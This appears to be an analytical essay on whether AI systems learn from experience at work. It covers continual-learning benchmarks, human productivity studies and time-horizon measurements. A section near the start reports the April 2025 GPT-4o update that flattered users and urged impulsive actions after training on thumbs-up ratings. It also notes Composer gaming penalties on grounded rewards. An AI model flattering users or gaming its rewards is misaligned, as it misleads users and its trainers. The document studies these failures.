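Cursor's 2026 models still depend heavily on conventional training. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further pretraining followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 started from the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. Live feedback probably refines abilities these models already have more than it creates new ones.

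### When approval taught flattery

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to succeed in live use, because real users are trying to get something done and will object to bad work. The argument is plausible for programming, where bad code eventually breaks. But it did not hold for an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days.

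An April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, encourage their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

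An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.6 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If quality makes up 80% of the reward and approval 20%, the honest answer earns more, 0.84 to 0.74. If the two count equally, the flattering answer earns more, 0.80 to 0.75. Changing the weights, with the same ratings, is enough to make training push the model towards flattery.

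OpenAI's standard tests of the GPT-4o update looked good, and so did a small user trial. Some expert testers thought the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. More feedback of the same kind would not have helped, since users liked the flattering answers. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Someone who gets bad advice about leaving a job may rate the advice highly that evening and regret the decision six months later, when the rating is already in the training data.

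### Rewards from consequences

The obvious remedy is to reward actions for their results. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) makes the best-known case for this. Silver led the development of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. Silver and Sutton object to what they call human prejudgement, in which a person scores an action before seeing its effects. A system trained this way can't discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate.

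Silver and Sutton want "grounded" rewards, which come from the effects of an action. A language tutor could learn from its student's exam results, and a health assistant from its user's sleep and resting heart rate. People can supply grounded rewards too, for example by tasting a cake and reporting whether it was good instead of guessing from the recipe. The agent would learn from one continuous stream of experience over months or years, so it could pursue goals that take that long.

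Silver and Sutton's main evidence is AlphaProof, a mathematics program from Google DeepMind. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written over many years, and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. But a proof checker responds quickly and reliably, while a user's heart rate depends on illness, holidays and much else besides an assistant's advice. An assistant that received one pass-or-fail result a month would get at most 12 bits of information a year from those results. Silver and Sutton propose that agents learn to predict the consequences of their actions, so that they can plan without waiting for every result. That would help, but an agent would need plenty of experience to predict accurately.

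Models can also game grounded rewards. Whether an edit stays in a user's code is a real consequence, yet Composer still found ways around the penalties. Silver and Sutton suggest letting users' satisfaction adjust how the system combines its other rewards. This would let people correct a badly chosen goal, but it would also bring back some of the pressure to please them.

### Whether imitation can teach a model to learn

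Patel thinks Sutton has identified real gaps in language models but distinguishes too sharply between imitation and learning from experience. According to *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), a summary of his response, Patel sees the two as continuous and pretraining as a useful starting point.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that a model can't acquire the ability to keep learning through imitation. In *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he imagines training a model to imitate a game-playing network as it improves from random play over a million training steps. Developers then freeze the model's weights and ask it to keep improving as the network would. The model would have to reproduce the effect of the network's millions of weight changes using only the temporary numbers it computes from its context, which Byrnes considers impossible in practice.

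As a test, Byrnes proposes training a language model on text without any linear algebra, then putting several textbooks on the subject in its context. He predicts that the model couldn't solve hard problems that go beyond the books. The ideas build on one another, so a reader who doesn't understand matrices can't make sense of eigenvectors. A model has a fixed number of layers to work out these ideas, and it has to start again with the same weights for every new token. A human student's brain changes as she studies, so a page she couldn't follow at first makes sense after a few weeks.

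The main reply is that a model can reason in writing. Its later layers reach a conclusion, the model writes it down, and its early layers can use it when they process the next token. Reinforcement learning could reward a model for writing explanations it can easily use. Byrnes answers that these explanations only add more textbook material, and that no text could explain eigenvectors to such a model in a single pass through its layers. Another reader attributes the problem to the transformer, the standard design for language models, rather than to imitation, and thinks a network with a suitable memory might avoid it.

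One commenter cited experiments in which networks trained on other agents' learning histories seemed to have learned how to learn. When questioned, the commenter conceded that a key graph didn't show the trained network doing better than the best play it had seen in training. Gemini learned Kalamang from a grammar book in its context, but the book relies on concepts such as nouns and verbs, which Gemini already had. Nobody had run the linear-algebra test when Byrnes proposed it.

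The argument is narrower than its title suggests. Byrnes accepts that a system could learn continually if its developers wrote a procedure for updating the weights, but he doubts that language models could use one to invent useful new concepts. Many jobs may not require inventing concepts. The exchange-rate rule, for example, combines ideas that any current model can already use.

### How many examples people and models need

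Scarce feedback would matter much less if models needed as few examples as people do. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. The ratio is between about 50,000 and a million or more. For driving, he estimates that Waymo and Tesla have used 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a teenager, even if all 16 years of the teenager's earlier experience count as practice.

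Amodei likened pretraining partly to evolution. But Patel points out that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so evolution can't have passed down a trained network in that form. It could still have provided a very good learning method.

Making models larger doesn't close the gap either. In a standard formula, a model's error in predicting text has a part that shrinks as the model grows and a part that shrinks as its training data grows:

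L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. DeepMind researchers published values of α = 0.34 and β = 0.28 in 2022. When developers divide computing power between N and D to minimize error, the model-size term is β/α, or 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large model would remove the model-size term, so the data term could grow by a factor of 1.82 without increasing the total error. The model would then need 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data. This is far smaller than a factor of 50,000, though the formula covers only one way of training.

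The gap between people and models is far smaller when a trained model learns from its context. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) compared people and a GPT model with an ideal statistical reasoner in a game where players see some numbers that follow a hidden rule, such as powers of two, and judge which other numbers belong. People's answers were about equally close to the ideal reasoner's however many examples they saw, while the GPT model needed four examples to get as close as people did. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra outperformed people when its reasoning was preserved.

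These measurements suggest that models learn inefficiently in training but can learn quickly once trained, at least on small, self-contained problems. Inefficient training matters most when a model has to learn a rule that only one firm uses, since nobody there will write thousands of corrections to teach it.

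## Tests of whether current systems improve with experience

Several research groups have tried to measure how much AI agents learn from work that is new to them. An ordinary benchmark can't measure this, because the system starts every task afresh and its score is the share it gets right. An assistant that prepares 70 of 100 expense reports correctly may have learned the firm's rules along the way, or it may have been good at expenses from the start. Even a score that rises over a sequence of reports doesn't prove that it learned, since the later reports may be easier.

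### Gain and normalised gain

A fair test runs the same system on the same tasks twice. In one run, the system keeps what it stored during earlier tasks. In the other, the tester wipes this before every task. The difference between the average scores is the gain. A hard task is hard in both runs, so its difficulty cancels out. Suppose the expenses assistant gets 60 of 100 reports right when it always starts afresh and 70 when it keeps its notes. Its gain is 10 points. To compare systems that start from different levels, researchers divide the gain by the headroom, which is the most the system could have gained:

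normalised gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

The assistant's normalised gain is 10/40, or 25%. A better assistant that goes from 90 to 95 gains fewer points but has a normalised gain of 50%, because it removed half its remaining mistakes.

A useful test reports the score as well as the gain, because an assistant can improve a lot and still do poor work. One that goes from 0 to 40 out of 100 has a normalised gain of 40%, yet it does worse than one that stays at 60 and learns nothing.

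### Six jobs with something to discover

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) applies this measure to six kinds of work. Each consists of a sequence of related problems with a hidden pattern that an agent can discover and use. The designers invented or disguised most of these patterns so that a model couldn't know them from pretraining. The software problems are an exception, because they use real bugs from two public projects. Experts in each field checked that the work was realistic and that experience should help.

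In the database job, an agent answers 40 questions about Amazon product reviews without knowing how the database is organised. The names give little away. Reviews of electronics are in a table called g2_reviews, for example, and a column called vrf records whether the reviewer really bought the product. Electronics prices are in cents and all other prices are in dollars. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A wrong answer scores zero, and a correct one scores

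1 − queries used / 15

An agent that first has to find the right table and column might need three queries to count the verified purchases, which earns it 0.80. An agent that remembers the table and column needs only one query and earns 0.93.

After question 20, the database changes. It gains a column of updated electronics prices but keeps the old column, so a query the agent remembers from earlier will still run and return an outdated price without an error message. Some dates also move to new columns, and a new table replaces an old one. The agent has to notice which of the things it learned are no longer true.

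Asawa and colleagues tested 12 combinations of a model and a way of remembering. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest normalised gain, 25.4%, when it kept the full history of its work in its context. The same model gained 18.2% when it kept its own notes instead. ACE, the system that maintains a playbook, gained 8.6% with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. That combination was the most expensive, at about $63 for all six jobs.

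Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. Comparisons using the same model only partly support this. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with its full history and 20.2% with Mem0, which extracts memories and retrieves the relevant ones, at almost the same cost. Keeping the full history is also easiest in short jobs, and the longest job they tested has 120 problems.

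The averages hide large differences between jobs. Dividing the published gains by the headroom gives these figures for Sonnet 4.6 with its full history:

| Job | What the agent can discover | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting furniture sales | Steady growth rates for groups of products | 71% |
| Answering database questions | What the tables and columns contain | 25% |
| Monitoring radio signals | Which channels are in use, even when silent | 24% |
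| Fixing software bugs | Where the relevant code is and how to test it | 23% |
| Estimating survival from a disease | Factors that five different studies share | 7% |
| Playing poker | The fixed habits of each opponent | 3% |

Almost half of the total comes from sales forecasting, and without it the average would be about 16%. Notes worked slightly better than the full history for sales but much worse for poker, where Sonnet's winnings fell from 2.6 big blinds a hand (a big blind is the larger of the compulsory bets) to just under one. This drop accounts for most of the overall difference between notes and full history.

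No agent could gain all of the headroom by learning. Full marks require an agent to answer all 40 questions correctly without a single query in the database job, and to list every channel from the first scan in the radio job, including some that have hardly transmitted yet. So 25.4% of the headroom is a larger share of what an agent could have learned, but nobody has worked out how much larger.

Asawa and colleagues' test, shortened to CL-Bench, is easily confused with CL-bench, an unrelated test from Tencent and Fudan University. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, each of the 1,899 tasks in the Tencent test gives the model new material to reason with, such as a fictional legal system. Nothing needs to carry over from one task to the next, so a high score shows that a model can learn from what it is given to read but doesn't show that it improves with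 experience.

### How agents misused their experience

Asawa and colleagues found that agents often kept wrong beliefs they had formed early, even after feedback that their answers were wrong. In other cases, agents revised their beliefs too readily. In the sales job, one agent decided that its forecast for king-size bed frames in New York was too high, so it predicted flat sales of about 228 a year for the next five years. When its score then fell from 0.945 to 0.936, it decided that the new forecast was too low and predicted growth of about 16% a year, from 321 to 580. The true growth rate in this job never changes, and an agent that weighed all its evidence would not have changed its forecast so much after one result.

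In the disease job, an agent had useful notes but didn't apply them. It had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients in each of 20 rounds, drawing on studies that recorded different things. In round 15, the data lacked the information that defined 28 of the groups. The agent had seen that information in earlier studies, but it dismissed the 28 groups as belonging to some other study and gave them all the same estimate, and its score was barely above zero.

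A system can also learn fast within one set of conditions but apply little of what it learned to the next. To measure this, Asawa and colleagues separated the gain on the first problem after a change, such as a new poker opponent, from the gain on later problems. With ACE, and with GPT-5.4 using its full history, almost none of the gain came from the first problem after a change, so those systems were mostly benefiting from repetition. Similarly, Tablan and colleagues found that lessons at the simulated bank helped when a request came back but not when the agent met a new one.

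The more capable models did not learn more. With full histories, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5%, less than the cheaper Sonnet 4.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.2%, while the smaller Gemini 3 Flash gained 16.4%. This counts against the idea that learning will improve automatically as models become more capable. Anthropic's result with the card game is evidence for that idea, but it concerns a later model.

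The leaderboard can't yet settle this. In late November 2026, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page still listed the original 12 systems, with slightly different figures (24.1% for the best). Snorkel AI, which helped build the test, had results for Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on some of its other benchmarks but not this one.

### Five assignments in a row

The *Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, covers a much wider range of work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks for 89 roles, from accounting to chip design. Each task has five assignments, called levels, in the same setting. One task involves an engineer who looks after an old processor design. The agent first works out which published bug fixes affect the company's chips, then measures the effect of one bug, adapts the fixes, prepares the design for security approval and finally writes a list of known faults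 for customers. Later levels use files and findings from earlier ones.

To pass a level, an agent has to satisfy every item on a checklist, which averages 19 items at the first level and 37 at the fifth. If it fails, it moves on to the next task, and the levels it never reached count as failures. Of 17 combinations of model and harness, the best was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code. It passed 42.2% of levels with one attempt at each, and 47.7% when it could get feedback on a failed attempt and try once more.

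These scores aren't evidence that agents can't learn, though they are easy to mistake for it. A system that learned nothing and had a 72.5% chance of passing any level it reached would pass 72.5% of first levels, 52.6% (0.725²) of second levels, and so on down to 20.0% of fifth levels. Its total would be 42.2%, the same as that of Opus 5, which also passed 20.0% of fifth levels.

Opus 5 may still have learned something, but the total score doesn't show whether it did. The later levels have longer checklists, so an agent that keeps passing at the same rate may be improving. But an agent reaches the later levels only in tasks it has been doing well, which would keep its pass rate up even without learning.

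The improvement from 42.2% to 47.7% doesn't measure learning across tasks either. Some of it would come from a second attempt even without feedback. The rest shows that agents can use a hint to correct their current work, not that they remember the hint for the next task.

The *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that isolating learning across tasks would require a matched run with the harness reset before each task, but it does not report one. The design also lets an agent start at the third level with the necessary files already prepared. Researchers could isolate learning within a task by comparing that agent with one that had completed the first two levels itself.

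The exam does show that leading agents rarely complete a long chain of professional assignments. Even with feedback, Opus 5 finished all five levels in only 28 of the 120 tasks. Results also depend heavily on the harness. With feedback and the same six models, the Hermes-Agent harness passed an average of 28.2% of levels, and OpenClaw passed 16.8%. Newer models didn't always do better. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 25.3% on one attempt, and its successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, passed 21.2%.

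Small differences between systems mean little because the work is marked by an AI grader, which can make mistakes. In a sample of 60 submissions, its marks differed from those of human graders on about 23 of 732 checklist items, and one item wrongly marked as failed is enough to end a task.

### Different kinds of change

Both of these tests leave the weights frozen. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) compares frozen models with models whose weights change. It tested eight methods on Qwen3-8B, the same small model as in the CLaaS experiment, and found that the best method depended on what was changing.

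The model was trained first on using tools, then on questions about company finances, then on biology. GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the version that scores best, raised the finance score by almost 40% during the finance stage, but nearly all of that gain disappeared during the biology stage. Distillation, in which the updated model learns partly by imitating an earlier version of itself, was slower but kept more of its gains. It was the only method that ended with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

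The next experiment reversed the result. The model had to learn facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia without losing facts that hadn't. Distillation now did badly, and its score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. GEPA learned the most new facts but also damaged old ones. GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method, gained an average of only 1.6 points on the changed facts, but it was the only method that trained all the weights without losing old facts as it learned new ones. An office assistant needs to do both, dropping the old exchange-rate rule when the firm replaces it and keeping everything else.

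GRPO did badly when the feedback was noisy. In a third experiment, the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether each share price would rise over the next 30 days. Chance strongly affects share prices over such a short period, so a correct prediction is often poor evidence of sound reasoning. GRPO became less accurate, while distillation raised accuracy on later years from about 50% to about 62%. The 62% figure is shaky because fewer later years remain to test on as training goes on.

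Cartridges and in-place test-time training, which compress or absorb context, mostly performed about the same as the untrained model when the tasks or facts changed. This is unsurprising for in-place training, which by design discards what it learned from each input before starting the next.

The final experiment is closest to office work. An agent used a copy of Gmail to carry out chains of steps, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. With an ACE playbook, a 32-billion-weight model completed 46.5% of three-step chains, compared with 32.4% without one. The 8-billion-weight model went from zero to 40% after training on successful examples, but these came from a stronger agent, not from its own experience. Success was close to zero on ten-step chains with every method.

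Two features of the study limit what we can conclude about the methods themselves. Outside the Gmail experiment, it tested only the 8-billion-weight model, with its reasoning mode turned off, and larger models may behave differently. The researchers also adapted some methods so that they could be compared. In the original version of self-distillation, for instance, the teacher has a worked example in its context, while in this study the teacher was just the model from the previous stage. The safest conclusion is that a score on one kind of change poorly predicts scores on the others.

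### Unfamiliar games

The most favourable results for current systems come from ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games without instructions. Prior knowledge of a game can account for hardly any of the score, so the score is easier to interpret than one on professional work.

The scoring compares an AI with people by the number of moves each needs. At launch, according to The Decoder, the formula for each level was

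score = (human moves / AI moves)², up to a maximum of 1

An AI that needs twice as many moves as a person scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. The human baseline was originally the second-best result of ten first-time players. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this rewarded luck, because one early guess in a game could rule out the shortest solution. The baseline is now the median result of the players who completed the level, drawn from about 500 members of the public.

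In March 2026, every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. By September, GPT-6 Astra's best score was 99.9%, in a run that preserved its hidden reasoning. ARC Prize reports that at its highest effort setting, Astra needed an average of 51.7% fewer moves per level than the human median. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). That score also required the special harness (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). The winner of the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition, where the winning systems can run offline, scored 72.56%.

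Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with a better one, which only preserved the model's own reasoning. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) therefore goes too far in crediting the harness with the difference.

Astra therefore learns new games from experience at least as efficiently as ordinary people, measured in moves. But the games don't test for outdated knowledge, as the database job does, or for knowledge that later assignments need, as the exam does.

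### Do deployed systems learn little?

Models from early 2026 improved only a little with experience. All 12 systems in *Continual Learning Bench* had a positive average gain, but even the best captured only about a quarter of the headroom, and much of its gain came from one job.

It is much less certain that the description still fits. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, leading models could barely score on ARC-AGI-3. Six months later, Astra had nearly completed it. The change in the human baseline makes the two scores hard to compare exactly, but it can't explain a jump of that size. Newer models may also do far better at the database questions. Until someone tests them with and without their history, the claim that deployed systems learn little rests partly on models their developers have already replaced.

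It also needs a comparison with people, which only ARC-AGI-3 provides. A normalised gain of 25% would be poor if a new analyst reached 80% on the same database, but respectable if the analyst reached 35%. Snorkel AI says it is working on human results for some of the tasks. The 40 database questions might take a person a day or two, so the human comparison should be one of the easier gaps to fill.

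Some newer tests examine more closely whether lessons carry over to unfamiliar work. In *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026), an agent in a simulated or physical environment completes two basic tasks and then attempts a harder one that combines them. The test compares this attempt with one by the same agent without the practice. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes AgentCL, a test by Shu and colleagues that uses controlled sequences of tasks in coding, research and language reasoning to assess both memory and the ability to combine lessons.

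All of these tests are much shorter than a job. The sequences in *Continual Learning Bench* run from 12 to 120 problems, while Patel's argument concerns an employee's first six months. Keeping the full history worked best, but this method runs into difficulty over that length of time because the history eventually outgrows the context window. The methods may therefore rank differently over thousands of problems.

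The largest gap in the tests concerns models whose weights change. *Continual Learning Bench* includes no such models, and the only model trained in the July study had 8 billion weights. Cursor's live comparison involved a commercial model, but not one that had spent months learning a single firm's work. A six-month trial in one firm could fill this gap if it compared a copy of a model trained on the firm's work with a copy that keeps notes and a copy that starts afresh.

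## Whether missing on-the-job learning explains what AI still cannot do

The claim that AI cannot do whole jobs mainly because it does not learn at work needs separate evidence. A system that learns nothing may still fail mainly for other reasons, such as misreading receipts. The claim also assumes that people improve a great deal at work, and economists have measured how much they improve.

### How much people improve at work

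Most studies infer learning from rising wages, but *Tenure and Output* (Shaw and Lazear, 2007) used records of how many windshields each worker installed at Safelite, an American company that replaces them. It followed 1,225 new workers for up to 19 months and found that output was 53% higher after a year than at the start. It compared each worker's output with his own earlier output, so the departure of weak workers doesn't inflate the figure.

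The 53% is an average across two pay schemes. Output rose by 62% among workers on hourly pay and by 37% among those paid per windshield, and weighting these figures by each scheme's new hires (688 and 409) gives 53%. Some of the rise may reflect growing effort rather than skill. *Tenure and output* (Shaw and Lazear, 2008), the journal version, gives the same 53% but reports that workers reached it within eight months. Either way, most of the learning came early. The economist Andrew Weiss found the same among newly hired production workers, who improved a lot in their first few months but not noticeably after six.

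A windshield installer who never improved would still do about two-thirds of the work of one with a year's experience (1/1.53). If every job were like this, the inability to learn would make AI less productive but would not prevent it from doing the work. But Shaw and Lazear warn that installing windshields is simple, and they expect people in more complex jobs to learn for longer and gain more.

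Software seems to be such a job. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, compared METR's own programmers with skilled outside contractors on real problems in METR's code. It reports that the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer. The range rests on four comparisons:

| Problem | Regular maintainer | Outside contractor | Ratio | Extra time |
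|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plotting program stops with an error | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 | 76 minutes |
| A statistical method ignores some weights | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 6 | 93 minutes |
| Half of a two-part problem | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 | 64 minutes |
| Ten files need comments | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 19 | 88 minutes |

Even these four cases are imperfect. The contractor's statistical fix still needed changes before the maintainers could accept it, and the contractor on the two-part problem worked on a slightly different version of it.

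The extra time varies much less than the ratio does, as we would expect if the contractors spent an hour or more getting to know the project, whatever the problem. If so, the large ratios apply mainly to short tasks, and an extra 90 minutes would hardly matter in a week's work. But longer tasks probably require more knowledge of the project, and we can't tell from four cases how much more.

METR gave the same problems to three AI models from 2024. They succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, and much less often than the maintainers' times would predict. In about 30 attempts, no model correctly added the comments to the ten files, which took a maintainer five minutes. The contractors often didn't know the project's tools, while the models knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of the code. This is some of the most direct evidence that knowledge of a particular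 workplace was what AI lacked, although the models are now two years old.

### What AI does without months in the job

In 2026, AI solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI in November. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that in December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major question about the possible shapes of space. OpenAI has also announced results on long-standing problems in geometry, cryptography and complexity.

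A human mathematician needs years of practice to attempt such problems, whereas a model is prepared for them by its training. The results therefore show that a system can do extremely demanding intellectual work without years in the job. They are weaker evidence about ordinary employment, because mathematicians write down nearly everything that matters to a proof, and the proof is equally valid at every university. They also don't show that learning during the work is unnecessary, since a system may learn a good deal while working on a single problem. AlphaProof, for example, can train itself on easier variants of a problem before solving it.

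Paid freelance projects are closer to an ordinary job. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) collects 240 of them, including architectural drawings, animations, games and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and three people judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, met that standard on 2.5% of the projects.

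Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model had reached 41.3% by November 2026. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9%. Each project is separate, so experience with the clients can't explain Fable 5.2's higher score.

Local knowledge also matters least in freelance work. Mazeika and colleagues made sure every brief contained enough information to do the job, and left out projects that involved talking to the client or working in a team. The index therefore shows that frozen models can complete a large and growing share of self-contained work. It was not designed to measure the advantage an employee has after six months in one firm.

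### OpenAI's own researchers

AI companies use their models within their own organisations, where local knowledge should matter more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much coding agents speed up the company's research. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company estimated how often agents finished delegated tasks without anyone stepping in. The estimate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

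These agents did nearly half of such work, which they could not have done if they had needed months of learning on the job. But over the same period, researchers learned on the job which tasks an agent could handle and changed what they delegated, so better models may not explain the whole rise. The researchers also supplied some of the judgment. Earlier OpenAI figures in eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* show that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

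Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models. An agent checking a training run can look for known signs of trouble. Agents may have failed the coding tasks because they lacked knowledge that only a company's engineers have, or because the code was harder to write, and the success rates don't show which explanation is right.

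### How long a task models can complete

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes. METR fits this curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls on longer tasks. If h is 40 hours and β is 1, the model would have an 80% chance of succeeding on a 10-hour task, 50% on a 40-hour task and 20% on a 160-hour task.

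The horizon has grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts it at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The Opus 4.6 estimate was very uncertain (95% interval 5.3 to 66 hours) because METR had few tasks that long. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) says, citing a report in The Information, that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

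The trend is more certain than the horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the measurements, allowing for more error in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR had consistently hired unusually fast or slow people, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could really be 17 or 92 hours.

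The choice of people to compare with the model matters even more for the argument about learning. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its human times describe someone with little or no prior context, such as a new hire or a freelance contractor. A 40-hour horizon therefore refers to a task that would take a newcomer 40 hours. If an experienced employee works ten times faster, as METR's maintainers did overall on the four short problems, the same task would take that employee four hours. If experience saves a fixed 90 minutes, it would take 38.5 hours. I suspect the second estimate is closer for most week-long tasks, because someone who spends a week on a task can learn a lot about the project along the way. METR would need to time experienced employees and newcomers on the same long tasks to find out.

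### Separating the causes of failure

A report that an agent failed rarely gives enough detail to show whether learning would have helped. At least five causes are worth separating, and each leaves different evidence:

| Cause | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Missing context | The error disappears when someone supplies the right document |
| Poor perception | The model misreads a picture even with complete instructions |
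| Poor computer use | The model chooses the right action but can't carry it out on the screen |
| Unreliability | The model succeeds on some attempts at the same task and fails on others |
| Failure to learn | The model repeats an error after someone has corrected it |

No published study appears to sort failures at work into these five groups, but several cover parts of the problem. Mazeika and colleagues analysed about 400 evaluations of the agents from 2025. They found poor quality in 45.6% of submissions, missing parts in 35.7%, corrupted files in 17.6% and inconsistencies between files in 14.8%. Some submissions had more than one of these problems. Failures included a video that ran for eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. Agents often couldn't check their own work when it involved images, sound or interaction, as in architecture and games.

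Few of these problems seem to come from not knowing the client. Even a freelancer who had never met the client would know that an eight-second video was wrong. Practice may still explain part of the difference, since the professionals had worked an average of more than 2,300 hours on the freelance platform Upwork. But that experience taught them a trade, which a developer can also teach a model before release.

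Weak visual perception and unreliability still limited AI models in 2026, at least on short questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, and traced 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of each question. Each question contains everything needed to answer it, so the exam doesn't test whether models also fail because they lack experience.

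The scores Anthropic published with Fable 5.2 allow a rough check on whether poor computer use or vision limits how well AI does freelance work. OSWorld 2.1 tests whether a model can operate a computer, and Chartography tests whether it can read charts.

| Model | Remote Labor Index | OSWorld 2.1 | Chartography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 89.3% | 73.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 87.2% | 64.4% |
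| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 79.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 83.5% | 44.8% |

Opus 5.5 operates a computer almost as well as Fable 5.2 but completes only about half as many freelance projects. GPT-6 Astra reads charts almost as well as Fable 5.2 and also completes about half as many. Neither skill alone explains the difference. None of the four models had experience with the clients, so a lack of experience can't explain why Fable 5.2 completed about twice as many projects as the others.

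EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test in which agents work through simulated nine-hour days with changing responsibilities and have to follow the organisation's rules. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed less than 20%. A missing ability to learn over months can't explain such large differences between models over a single day, but it could explain some of the days that even the best model failed.

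### When the answer is in the office

The strongest evidence that AI fails for lack of context comes from tests that supply the context and measure the effect. At the simulated bank, supplying the right documents raised the best score from about 25% to about 40%, which removed only about a fifth of the failures. The documents contained the bank's rules but not the lessons an experienced clerk would have learned from applying them, so experience may prevent more than a fifth of the failures.

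AI-written code can fail because of ordinary mistakes or because the AI lacks local knowledge of a project. METR asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 pieces of code written by AI. According to daily.dev, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the code that passed the automatic tests. Some of it did not fully work or broke something else, which a careful newcomer might also have noticed. Some fell short of the project's quality standards, which a regular contributor would know better. The agents had only one attempt, whereas human contributors often revise their code after a review. An agent that remembered such reviews might avoid some of the rejections.

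In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) compared AI with experienced staff by giving models tasks from their own everyday work at Epoch AI, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and applying the standards they expect of colleagues. The test covered 11 tasks and six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The top models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned an average of 65% of the marks. Hong (2026) later repeated the exercise with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard for an employee.

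Epoch's result is better evidence than the freelance index that learning on the job matters, because the human standard includes everything the staff have learned about the organisation. But the models may also lack the judgment that Epoch's staff had when they were hired. Epoch could test this by giving the tasks to a capable new employee on their first day. If the newcomer also scored about 65%, most of the gap would come from experience at Epoch.

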